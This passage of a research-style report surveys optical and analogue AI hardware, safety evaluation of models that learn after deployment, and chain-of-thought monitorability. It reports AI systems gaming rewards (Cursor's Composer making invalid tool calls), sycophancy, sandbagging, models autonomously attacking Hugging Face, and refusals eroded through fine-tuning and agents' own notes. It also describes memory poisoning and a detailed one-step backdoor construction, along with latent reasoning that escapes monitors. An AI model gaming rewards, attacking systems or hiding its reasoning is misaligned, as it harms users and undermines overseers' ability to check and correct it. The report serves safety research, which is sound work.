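Microsoft's analogue optical computer avoids most of the conversions. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, used 16 tiny lamps whose brightness represents the numbers. The light from each lamp spreads across a row of pixels that represent weights, and 16 detectors each add up one column. Analogue circuits apply the nonlinear step and drive the lamps again. One trip round the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds and changes the state $s$ according to

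$$s_{t+1} = \alpha s_t + \beta W \tanh(s_t) + b + x$$

where $x$ is the input, $b$ is learned, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the signals. The loop repeats until $s$ stops changing, after about nine trips in the tests, and only then does a converter read the result. Noise does less harm than in an ordinary deep network because each trip pulls $s$ back towards the same resting point.

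The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs sixteen small networks in turn. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, its labels matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8% of inputs. However, a digital layer first compressed each image from 784 numbers to 16. That layer had 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part. The loop settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled the result for 6,400 nanoseconds to reduce noise.

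Kalinin and colleagues project 500 trillion operations per joule, the number most likely to appear in headlines, by assuming a machine that has 100 million weights, makes two billion trips a second and uses 800 watts of power. The prototype has 256 weights and makes about 50 million trips a second.

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative measurements from 2026, made on a chip with nine inputs and three outputs. The average error in a single optical multiplication was 19.4%. Averaging four readings cut it to 10.9%, and averaging more readings reduced it no further than about 3%. The chip classified 98.1% of handwritten digits correctly with four readings, compared with 91% with single readings. On a harder set of small colour photographs, it classified 72.0% of 400 test images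 correctly.

Changing all 27 weights took 62 milliseconds. Meyer's team attributes the delay mostly to the control electronics, which engineers could improve, but at that speed, one pass through a language model with 8 billion weights would take about seven months.

The team estimates the chip's efficiency at 0.022 trillion operations per joule, about 250 times worse than Nvidia's H200. Most of the power goes to converters and amplifiers. An $n \times n$ array does $n^2$ multiplications but needs only about $2n$ converters, so efficiency should rise with size. Matching the H200 this way would take an array with more than 1,000 inputs and outputs. A simulation by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the chip, suggests that this design cannot grow beyond about 100 inputs and outputs, because the laser power it needs rises too steeply.

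The same simulation also covers the interferometer mesh and a design that uses microrings, tiny loops that each let through an adjustable share of one colour of light. The table compares the simulated results with those from real chips.

| System | Size | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer's chip | 9 × 3 | 0.022 | Estimate for the prototype |
| Lightmatter's processor | Four of 128 × 128 | 0.82 | Company's figures |
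| Design of Meyer's type | Up to 100 × 100 | At most 0.4 | Simulation |
| Interferometer mesh | Up to 800 × 800 | At most 10 | Simulation |
| Microrings | Up to 100 × 100 | At most 15 | Simulation |
| IBM's Hermes, analogue but electronic | 64 of 256 × 256 | 9.76 | Working chip |
| Nvidia H200, digital | n/a | 5.65 | Manufacturer's figures |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 100 million weights | 500 | Projection |

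The H200 figure assumes that half of the weights are zero; otherwise it is about 2.8. The precisions also differ, so only large gaps in the table are meaningful. Even so, the simulated upper limits for optical chips are close to what an electronic analogue chip already achieves. Losses are a particular problem for meshes. If each interferometer loses 0.23 decibels, a signal that passes through 101 of them keeps about 0.5% of its light.

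Companies have made bolder claims in 2026, with less data to check them against. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) announces a server that runs Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights in real time, using light for part of the computation, with "up to 90%" lower energy use. It gives no measurements of speed, accuracy or power. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, a company press release from November, describes a language model that runs partly on an AMD graphics chip and partly on an optical chip. The optical chip replaces an attention layer with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Notebookcheck's *Light-based chip claims 100× faster, more efficient performance than Nvidia A100* covers LightGen, an all-optical chip for generative AI from two Chinese universities. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer chips are several times faster.

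### What cheaper arithmetic would save

Suppose matrix arithmetic takes a share $f$ of a system's energy and new hardware makes it $s$ times cheaper. The new total, as a fraction of the old, is

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

With $f = 0.6$ and $s = 10$, this is $0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46$, so the whole system uses about 2.2 times less energy. If the arithmetic used no energy at all, the system would still use only 2.5 times less. If ordinary hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, the rate in Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute, the 2.2-fold saving equals a little under two years of progress.

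The 60% is an assumption, and for many uses it is far too high. Patel and Singh cite figures, for an older generation of chips, of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to read 64 bits from a separate memory chip and a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). Reading a 16-bit weight then takes 325 to 650 picojoules. If a model is writing text for one user, it uses each weight once per token, so arithmetic accounts for roughly 1% of the combined energy and an optical processor would save almost none. If 64 users share each reading, the energy for reading falls to 5 to 10 picojoules per use and arithmetic becomes a large share of the total.

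Optical processors therefore suit work that reuses each weight many times, such as serving many users together or reading a long prompt. Lumai aims its server at reading prompts. A study of "optical transformers" that Patel and Singh cite likewise found that optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

### Light between chips

Companies are much closer to selling optical hardware that carries data between chips than optical hardware that calculates. Optical links and switches can replace electrical ones inside a data centre, and they make moving data more efficient, which optical calculation does not. Patel and Singh observe that the firms that set out to calculate with light have mostly found their market in carrying data. Lightmatter opens the announcement of its processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. Its Passage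 M1000, announced in 2025, can carry 114 trillion bits a second.

Some of this equipment is also still at the prototype stage. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) describes a laboratory device with 8 ports, while the mirror-based switches Google uses have 136.

An optical link delivers the same bits as a copper wire, so the model's outputs don't change and every existing test still applies. Optical links could make training runs cheaper and larger, but they are an evolution of the current paradigm. News about "photonic AI" often covers both links and processors, but rapid growth in link sales is not evidence that optical computation is about to arrive.

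### Other unconventional chips

Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a component. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in each column add together, so the chip can compute without moving the weights. IBM's Hermes is the strongest example, with 9.76 trillion operations per joule. It holds only about 4 million weights, so a model with 8 billion would need about 1,900 such chips. It also needs converters between analogue and digital signals. Meyer's team cites a range of 1.74 to 9.34 trillion operations per joule for analogue electronic chips, depending on the task. These chips are still mostly in research.

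Neuromorphic chips save energy by imitating nerve cells that stay silent until they have a signal to send, provided most of them are silent at any time. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion and uses about 2,000 watts. Patel and Singh report that SpikeGPT, a language model of this type with 216 million weights, used about five times less energy on suitable hardware. They judge that no neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model. BrainChip sells a design for small devices that run on milliwatts.

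Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise, which other chips suppress, to draw samples from a probability distribution. They could suit models that generate images by repeated random steps. In 2025 the start-up Extropic estimated that its design could match graphics chips on a simple image test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate relied on simulation, and the test used tiny images.

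Other chips are instead fully digital but specialized for one architecture or model. Etched designs chips that run only transformers, and a more extreme version builds the weights of a single model into the circuit. Patel and Singh calculate that Nvidia's B200 can generate at most 2,000 tokens a second for one user when running an 8-billion-weight model at four bits per weight, because it has to read the weights from memory. In early 2026 the start-up Taalas claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for a chip with such a model built in. This hardware poses the least scientific risk of the four kinds because it uses ordinary transistors. The commercial risk is that the model may be out of date before the chip has paid for itself.

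### Why the change would be slow

Hooker argues that ideas succeed partly because they suit the machines people already own, an effect called the hardware lottery. The same effect makes it hard for a new machine to succeed, because developers have spent years adapting the leading models to the old one. Patel and Singh trace a series of attention variants that each store fewer keys and values than standard attention, and attribute these changes to the limited speed of digital memory. An optical chip has to run these models well even though they weren't designed for it, and developers have little reason to design models for optical chips until many people have one.

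Software and factories add to the delay. Graphics chips bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, and the five largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on data centres in 2025. Builders of new chips try to make them work with existing software and factories. Lightmatter and Meyer's team both connected their processors to PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and Meyer's chip was made on an existing production line for silicon optics. But Lightelligence says immature manufacturing and a shortage of suitable packaging still hold optical chips back.

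The strongest argument for optics is that AI needs less precision than it used to. Lightmatter notes that the standard has fallen from 32 bits to as few as 4 for some uses. Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the light required by a factor of 256, but it reduces a digital multiplier's energy use only about fourfold, because that energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. However, the converters use most of the power in an optical system, and their power use doesn't fall by a factor of 256.

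New hardware could also change which architectures developers prefer. Microsoft's machine is suited to models that repeatedly update their internal numbers until the values settle, which are slow to run on digital chips. Kalinin and colleagues hope to use it for reasoning in language models of this kind. If such machines became cheap, developers would have a reason to replace written chains of thought with latent reasoning, which takes place in internal numbers that people can't read. The main effect of new hardware on safety might then come from the models developers choose to run on it.

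Few forecasts give dates, and those with the earliest dates come from companies with a commercial interest in the hardware. Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems in the second half of 2027, and Lumai has offered its server for evaluation since April 2026. Kalinin and colleagues envisage machines with 0.1 to 2 billion weights but set no date. Other sources suggest slower change. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will keep 70 to 75% of the accelerator market through the decade. In 2020, Hooker estimated that hardware based on new materials would take ten to twenty years, which points to the 2030s.

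Given the measured efficiencies, the chance that optical processors will do most of the calculation for leading models by 2030 is probably no more than a few percent. Niche optical products are likely by then. AI systems could shorten these timelines by speeding up chip design, but factories would still need time to make and test each version.

### When the same weights behave differently

On digital hardware, copies of a model are almost interchangeable. Small rounding differences between chips can change an answer, but testing one copy still gives a developer good evidence about all of them. On analogue hardware, that evidence is weaker for several reasons.

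Random noise can make the same chip give different outputs for the same input. Averaging reduces this variation but takes time, so an operator trying to cut costs might choose a faster setting with less averaging after the developer had tested the more accurate one. On Meyer's chip, the faster setting lowered accuracy in recognizing digits from 98% to 91%.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they grow faster as results are added together. To multiply by a large matrix, a small chip has to split the matrix into $K$ pieces and add the results. Random errors partly cancel and grow as $\sqrt{K}$, about as fast as the signal, so the relative error stays about the same. Systematic errors all point the same way, so they grow as $K$. With 100 pieces, a systematic error becomes ten times larger relative to the signal. A chip that passes tests on small models can therefore fail on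 large ones.

Chips also change over time. The colour that a microring responds to drifts with temperature, and Lightmatter had to actively control each of about a million optical components to keep its processor stable. Meyer's team checked stability for two hours and found that the error stayed within 1.1% of its average, but a commercial server has to run for years. If its components age, the model's behaviour could shift without any retraining, and periodic checks would have to distinguish ordinary wear from changes that matter.

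Finally, no two analogue chips are quite alike. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* lists manufacturing differences, temperature changes and interference between channels as reasons a network trained on a digital computer can lose much of its accuracy on an optical chip. Engineers' two main remedies have opposite effects on testing.

Meyer's team added random noise during training so the network learned to tolerate errors in general. The weights should then work on any similar chip, though the team showed this on only one. The alternative is to train on the chip itself, so that the weights compensate for its particular faults. *Online training and pruning of multi-wavelength photonic neural networks* presents this as a way to overcome the differences between chips that limit larger systems. A blog post, *Integrated Photonic Neural Network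 with On-Chip Backpropagation Training* (2026), describes a *Nature* paper of the same name by Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, whose optical chip does its own training. An earlier chip that Ashtiani helped build could only run a network trained elsewhere.

Hinton took the second approach to its conclusion in his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. Ordinary software is immortal, because the same program or weights can run on a new machine when the old one breaks. He argued that if engineers gave that up, they could use cheap, imprecise analogue hardware that needs very little power, and let each device learn to use its own quirks. The weights would then be useless on any other device, and its learning would be lost when it failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation". A device could still pass on its knowledge, imperfectly, by letting another learn to imitate its answers.

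Testing such systems would resemble factory quality control. If an inspector tests $n$ randomly chosen devices and finds no dangerous ones, the 95% upper limit on the share that are dangerous is about $3/n$. After 300 clean tests, up to 1% could still be dangerous, or 10,000 in a million devices. Showing that the share is below one in a million would take about three million tests, which is more than the number of devices, so a developer would have to test every device and retest each one as it aged.

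Mortal systems would also have safety advantages. A thief who copied the weights would gain little, and a system could not escape human control simply by copying itself to another computer. But developers could no longer train a model once and run it on a million chips, or combine what many copies had learned. That would be a large commercial loss, so they have strong reasons to prefer hardware that runs standard weights. Mortal computation is therefore most likely to appear first in small, cheap devices, where low power use matters more than exact copying.

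## Safety evidence on models that change after release

A model's behaviour can change after release, either unintentionally as components in an analogue chip age, or deliberately through continual learning, which can also run on ordinary digital chips. In both cases, the system people use may no longer match the one the developer tested. Experiments, mostly on small models, show that further learning can weaken safety even when the new material is harmless. No one yet knows how fast this would happen in a leading product.

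### Why a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes today's sequence as training, freezing, testing and release. Freezing makes the tests useful because users get a model with the same weights as the one tested. If the model refuses to write malware for the testers, that result is incomplete, since they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, but it still applies until the next version.

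The essay's example of a system without this property is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Sometimes a user objects to a refusal and explains that she tests security for a living. Most users who object are honest, so CodeBot learns to satisfy them by giving way, and after thousands of conversations it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. CodeBot might also pick up knowledge of software exploits from security researchers, or become more cautious whenever a conversation looks like a test.

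Small losses of this kind would add up. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests at release, and each daily update removes 0.1% of the remaining refusal rate. After $n$ days the rate is

$$R_n = 0.99 \times 0.999^{\,n}$$

which is about 83% after 180 days. This is arithmetic with invented numbers, not a measurement. In this example the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises from 1% to 17%, yet no single day looks alarming. A test with 500 harmful prompts would find about 5 failures on the first day, 5 or 6 on the next, and 15 after 20 days. A developer who compared each version only with the previous day's might never see a significant drop. One who compared it with the original release would notice within a few weeks.

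The number of versions is another problem. Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that current safety tests are too expensive to repeat constantly. She imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

### Products that already learn from their users

The coding tool Cursor comes fairly close to CodeBot. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and uses them to adjust all the weights. The company can release a new version every five hours. It runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, before each release, so the weights of each version still don't change while people use it, though that may be for only a few hours.

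Composer also learned to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem with edits because it was already measuring them, and changed the reward. That kind of monitoring would not reveal a slow decline in how often a model refuses rare harmful requests.

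OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes a problem that the company's usual testing missed, though that testing includes safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. This was a single, deliberate update to a frozen model, so a system that learned from ratings every day would give its developer many more chances to make the same mistake.

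### How harmless training weakens safety

The best evidence about learning in the weights comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety, and that ordinary, harmless data can weaken it too. Other researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

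Bach's team wanted to know which examples do the damage. They took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers and calculated how strongly each would push on the weights, which is the size of its gradient:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i; \theta_0) \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the instruction, $y_i$ the desired answer and $\theta_0$ the original weights. They then trained separate copies of a model on 3,000 examples each. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights, originally answered 2.1% of a set of harmful requests. It answered 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on examples with medium-sized gradients.

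The damaging examples were innocuous. They tended to be short-answer questions, where the model would normally write a paragraph but the answer in the data was only a word or two. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples move the model back towards its state after pretraining, before it learned to refuse. The model's outputs did move in that direction, but the evidence from the gradients was modest.

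In a second experiment, closer to continual learning, three models learned general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests they answered, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
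| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Separate directions in weight space for each task | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, halved the problem in one model and barely helped in another. Its designers meant it to preserve skills, and a method can evidently do that without preserving refusals. Training only on examples with moderate gradients worked best, but Qwen2.5 still answered about five times as many harmful requests as before training, and the method needs 51% more computation. It also discards the examples that differ most from what the model already does, so if a company wanted its assistant to give terse answers,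 the method might remove the examples that teach this.

The results varied a lot between stages, and none of these models is close to the frontier. Larger models with more thorough safety training might lose its effects more slowly.

Models can also become less safe while practising on tasks they set themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed models that invented programming problems and trained on their own solutions. Scores on safety tests fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the practice data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of these models had only been pretrained, however, so they had little safety training to lose. More worryingly, in the examples the paper describes, an agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites after it trained itself.

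The damage was hard to repair. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

### Written notes can have the same effect

An agent that learns by keeping notes can become less safe even though its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model work through three rounds of software repairs and write down the strategies it had learned. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its context, it refused 54.4%, and when it was also told to treat them as reference material, it refused 66.9%. Because the weights never changed, deleting the notes would restore the tested behaviour, which is a large advantage over fine-tuning. But the notes would have looked like ordinary tips on fixing software, so a reviewer would probably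 not have seen a reason to delete them.

The change can also be abrupt. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved steadily for the first 50. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and came to associate refunds with high ratings. By the next test, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. The simulation was small, with only ten test questions at each check, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

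Changes to the program around a model can also affect safety. One system improved its own programming workflow until it wrote three drafts and picked the best. It tended to pick the most detailed draft, including for harmful requests, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher situation by planting misleading entries in agents' memories and simulating users who praised risky shortcuts. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of questions on subjects such as health and finance in the first round, and to 83.1% in the third. Most of the harm therefore came from the planted entries rather than the later feedback. A safety instruction cut the third-round figure to 53.7%, and adding a tool for correcting memories cut it to 26.9%. On tasks that involved outside tools, the same two measures reduced the figure only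 from 90.4% to 81.7%.

### A model built to pass its tests and then fail

All this damage was accidental, apart from the planted memories. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) asked what a malicious developer could hide in a model's weights.

Two models that give identical outputs can behave differently after the same further training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two versions. Suppose each version then takes one step of gradient descent on a single example, with input 1 and target 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Each weight changes in proportion to the other. For the same input, the first version now has weights of 1.1 and 1.1 and outputs 1.21, while the second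 has weights of 10.01 and 1.1 and outputs about 11.

Large networks allow the same manoeuvre with matrices, because

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)$$

for any invertible matrix $A$. Bakman's team proved that someone can choose $A$ so that one training step on given data, however harmless, makes the network produce a forbidden answer. Testers who see only outputs can't rule this out, even with unlimited questions. The number of forbidden answers that a network can hide grows with its number of hidden units.

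For real language models the team used training in place of this construction. They minimised the sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta;\ \text{safe answers}) + L(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta;\ \text{harmless data});\ \text{harmful answers})$$

The first term keeps the model well behaved now. The second rewards it for misbehaving after one ordinary training step on 32 harmless examples.

Before the single update step, a Llama model with 3 billion weights gave safe replies to 95.4% of a set of harmful instructions, and afterwards to only 8.5%. Versions of the model trained for other failures either began to lie, with accuracy on trivia questions falling from 54.9% to 6.2%, or revealed all the supposedly forgotten facts in a privacy test. In an unmodified copy of the Llama model, safe replies fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. Other examples from the same collection triggered the failure nearly as well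 as the original 32, and a different set of general instructions left 22.3% of replies safe. School mathematics problems had little effect, leaving 92.3% safe. Bakman and colleagues also report that the failure persists over hundreds of update steps.

They don't claim that such fragility arises without deliberate effort, and the stability of the unmodified model suggests that one step rarely does much harm. The practical danger is in the supply chain. A company that downloaded an open-weight model, tested it thoroughly and then let it learn from its staff would be exposed to whoever trained the original. It could also test a copy after some sample updates, but the mathematics result shows that this check could miss a trigger that responds to the company's real data but not to the sample.

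### Whether a model's values could change

A model can refuse less often without having new goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post from the research group Aether, proposes three ways a learning system's goals and values might change after release.

One route is uncurated experience. A developer can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. The evidence for this route includes the refund agent, Composer's evasions and the fine-tuning studies, but most of it concerns particular habits. Emergent misalignment comes closest to a general change of character, but researchers produced it by training on deliberately bad examples.

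Another is reflection. An agent with many separate values might come to see them all as cases of one simpler value, as some people move from everyday morality to the view that only total welfare matters. The post calls this value systematisation. An agent might start to reflect because two of its goals conflict, or because it meets a situation that its instructions don't cover. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude do. A learning agent could keep the conclusions it reaches, which a frozen model loses when the conversation ends.

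This is still conjecture. The next post in the series, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), suggests experiments that could test it, such as giving a model two conflicting goals and putting it in a situation where both apply. It also takes seriously the objection that agents might reflect only on how to achieve their goals and never on the goals themselves.

The last route is shared memory. If many copies of an agent read and write the same memory, one copy's conclusions could reach all the others, and values that motivate an agent to influence future copies would spread best. Something similar has happened with human help, when some chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the persona in other people's conversations. Direct spread between agents remains a conjecture.

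### Text or weights, and how far from the tested model

Aether's posts argue that the danger depends heavily on whether the learning method lets people read what the system has learned and whether it limits how far the system can drift from the version the developer tested.

Lessons stored as text are easier to inspect and correct than lessons stored in weights. A reviewer can read a memory file and correct or delete a line, and an automatic filter can check what the agent saved. Nobody has a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a set of weights. Small add-on matrices such as LoRA adapters are a partial exception. A developer can restore the tested model by detaching the whole adapter, even without being able to read what it learned, but this discards everything learned since. Storing memory and personality as text also creates a risk, because an agent could copy them to another computer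 without stealing any weights.

Bounded, readable learning may be enough for most office work, but harder research might need larger changes to the weights. Byrnes doubts that language models can keep inventing new fields at all, and thinks they would certainly need weight updates to do it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might keep agents with unbounded updates mostly for internal use and sell tested snapshots. This would protect customers from untested drift, but the least predictable systems would be working inside the laboratories, where outsiders have the least access.

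Learning after release could also make AI safer. If an agent's memories were readable, overseers could see what it has concluded as well as what it does. Developers could also correct mistakes sooner, as Cursor can by releasing a new version within hours. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, provided it was honest, whereas current models have often lost their earlier reasoning by the time someone asks about it. But methods that teach new skills well may not teach good behaviour as well, and the failed repair in Shao's experiment is a discouraging sign.

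### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026) that evaluators should study how a system's abilities and tendencies change with experience. They propose two tools. The first is a sandbox in which copies of the system spend many sessions with simulated users, some hostile. Evaluators periodically pause the learning and test each copy, gradually mapping the kinds of behaviour the system can develop. The second is a monitor trained on the sandbox records. It would use a deployed system's current state and next inputs to forecast how the system's behaviour will change, and would warn when the forecast becomes unreliable.

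Forecasting could fail if learning systems are chaotic, as the weather is. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, so a forecast remains useful only until

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error that the forecaster can accept and $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. If differences double with every session, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 sessions.

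A sandbox could also miss rare outcomes. A system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and every simulated run might settle into a harmless one while an unusual series of real conversations leads to a harmful one. As with spot checks on analogue devices, a series of harmless runs only puts an upper bound on how common harmful outcomes are, and that bound assumes the simulated users behave like real people.

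Shao's refund agent shows how this might look in practice. A monitor that had seen only its first fifty conversations would have had little reason to predict trouble in the next ten. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments, and they say only evidence from real systems can show how serious these obstacles are. They suggest that developers prefer learning rules under which small differences shrink over time, limit how much a system can learn before the next check, and add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts fail.

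### How well the remedies would work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses and considers none of them fully developed. The first is a drift limit, which would require a new evaluation once a system had moved a certain distance from its tested version. The hard part is choosing what to measure. Bach's team tried penalising departures from the original model's outputs, which made almost no difference to safety. A hard limit would be stricter than a penalty, but other work the team cites found that safety holds across a region of weight space and then collapses at the edge, so even a short distance could be too far. Limiting changes in behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a secret set of prompts, seems more promising. Those changes should always be measured against the version that passed the full evaluation.

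Logs of what a system has learned would help investigators after an accident. In the refund case, the logs showed the cause directly. They would be less useful for preventing accidents, because a log of Bach's most damaging examples would look like a list of quiz answers. Recording the size of each example's gradient would make the log more informative but require more computing resources.

A third proposal is to separate a stable part, which holds the safe behaviour, from a plastic part that learns. The closest method in Bach's comparison gives each task its own directions in weight space. It improved safety in all three models, but in Qwen2.5 it lowered the average score on the new tasks from 59.1% to 55.7%. Separation alone may not be enough, since Shao's coding agent lost almost half of its refusals even though its entire model was frozen. The stable part would need to be able to block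 an output. A fixed classifier that checks every answer could do this. Chan lists such classifiers among the few existing tools that might still work, but she doubts they would be enough.

Repeated testing has the most support in practice, because Cursor already does it several times a day for one shared model. Testing thousands of private versions would be harder, but a large provider could afford to automate it. Running five hundred prompts a day for each of a thousand customers would produce half a million answers a day. Tests that take experts weeks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, would have to wait for larger changes. Developers would similarly need to recheck their protocols for containing models they do not trust.

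Chan and the Oxford initiative warn that a system might learn from safety tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. Testers can prevent it from learning directly from a test by testing a copy and then deleting it, but they can't stop it from learning about the tests in other ways, such as reading about them online.

Cursor's cycle also suggests a compromise that needs no scientific breakthrough. A developer could let a system learn in batches, freeze each new version, compare it with the original release, and keep the previous version ready to restore if problems appear. Customers would wait a few hours for updated weights, and in the meantime the system could keep most of what it needed to remember in readable notes.

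## Whether oversight methods carry over to new architectures

A developer who freezes and tests each new version still has to monitor it in use. One of the best ways to do this today is to read the model's chain of thought, but how well this works depends on the architecture. A transformer has to write down any long piece of reasoning, while some of its possible successors could do the same reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

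### Why transformers reason in writing

When an AI agent does badly at a piece of safety research, its code and results may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as a case where the agent's written reasoning could settle the question. Written reasoning also helps after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*).

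Transformers write their reasoning down because information within the network passes only from lower layers to higher ones. A high layer can influence a low one only by helping to choose a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. For example, suppose a network with 60 layers has to apply a number-scrambling rule 500 times in a row. If there is no shortcut, each step needs the result of the one before, and the network will run out of layers long before the end. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

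Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) built their case for monitoring on this property in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The 41 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They called the chance to read a model's reasoning "new and fragile", and warned that models which reason in internal states could remove it. The argument covers only tasks hard enough to need many steps. A model can take a simple harmful action without writing anything first, and nothing in the architecture ensures that what it does write is honest.

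### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure how many steps in a row a network can compute without passing through anything people can read. It works for any network, including designs with no clear layers, where counting layers doesn't help much. They break the calculation into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path that avoids every marked point, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same calculation.

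Operations that can run in parallel count as one step of depth. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2 (a multiplication and an activation function), the second has a depth of 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output has a depth of 3 (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), for a total depth of 9.

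For a full-sized transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the vectors and $S$ the number of tokens. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17)$, or 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. The model can reason for as long as it likes, but it can't go more than about 5,000 operations without writing something. The table applies the same formula to other designs built from this network.

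| Design | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | 5,160 |
| The same network run four times for each token | 20,640 |
| The same network, with 1,000 reasoning steps kept as internal numbers | About 5.2 million |
| The same network, with an unreadable memory that it can read and rewrite | No fixed limit |

The case in the last row is a concern for continual learning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if a model can save vectors in one session and build on them in the next, the depth can grow for as long as the system is in use.

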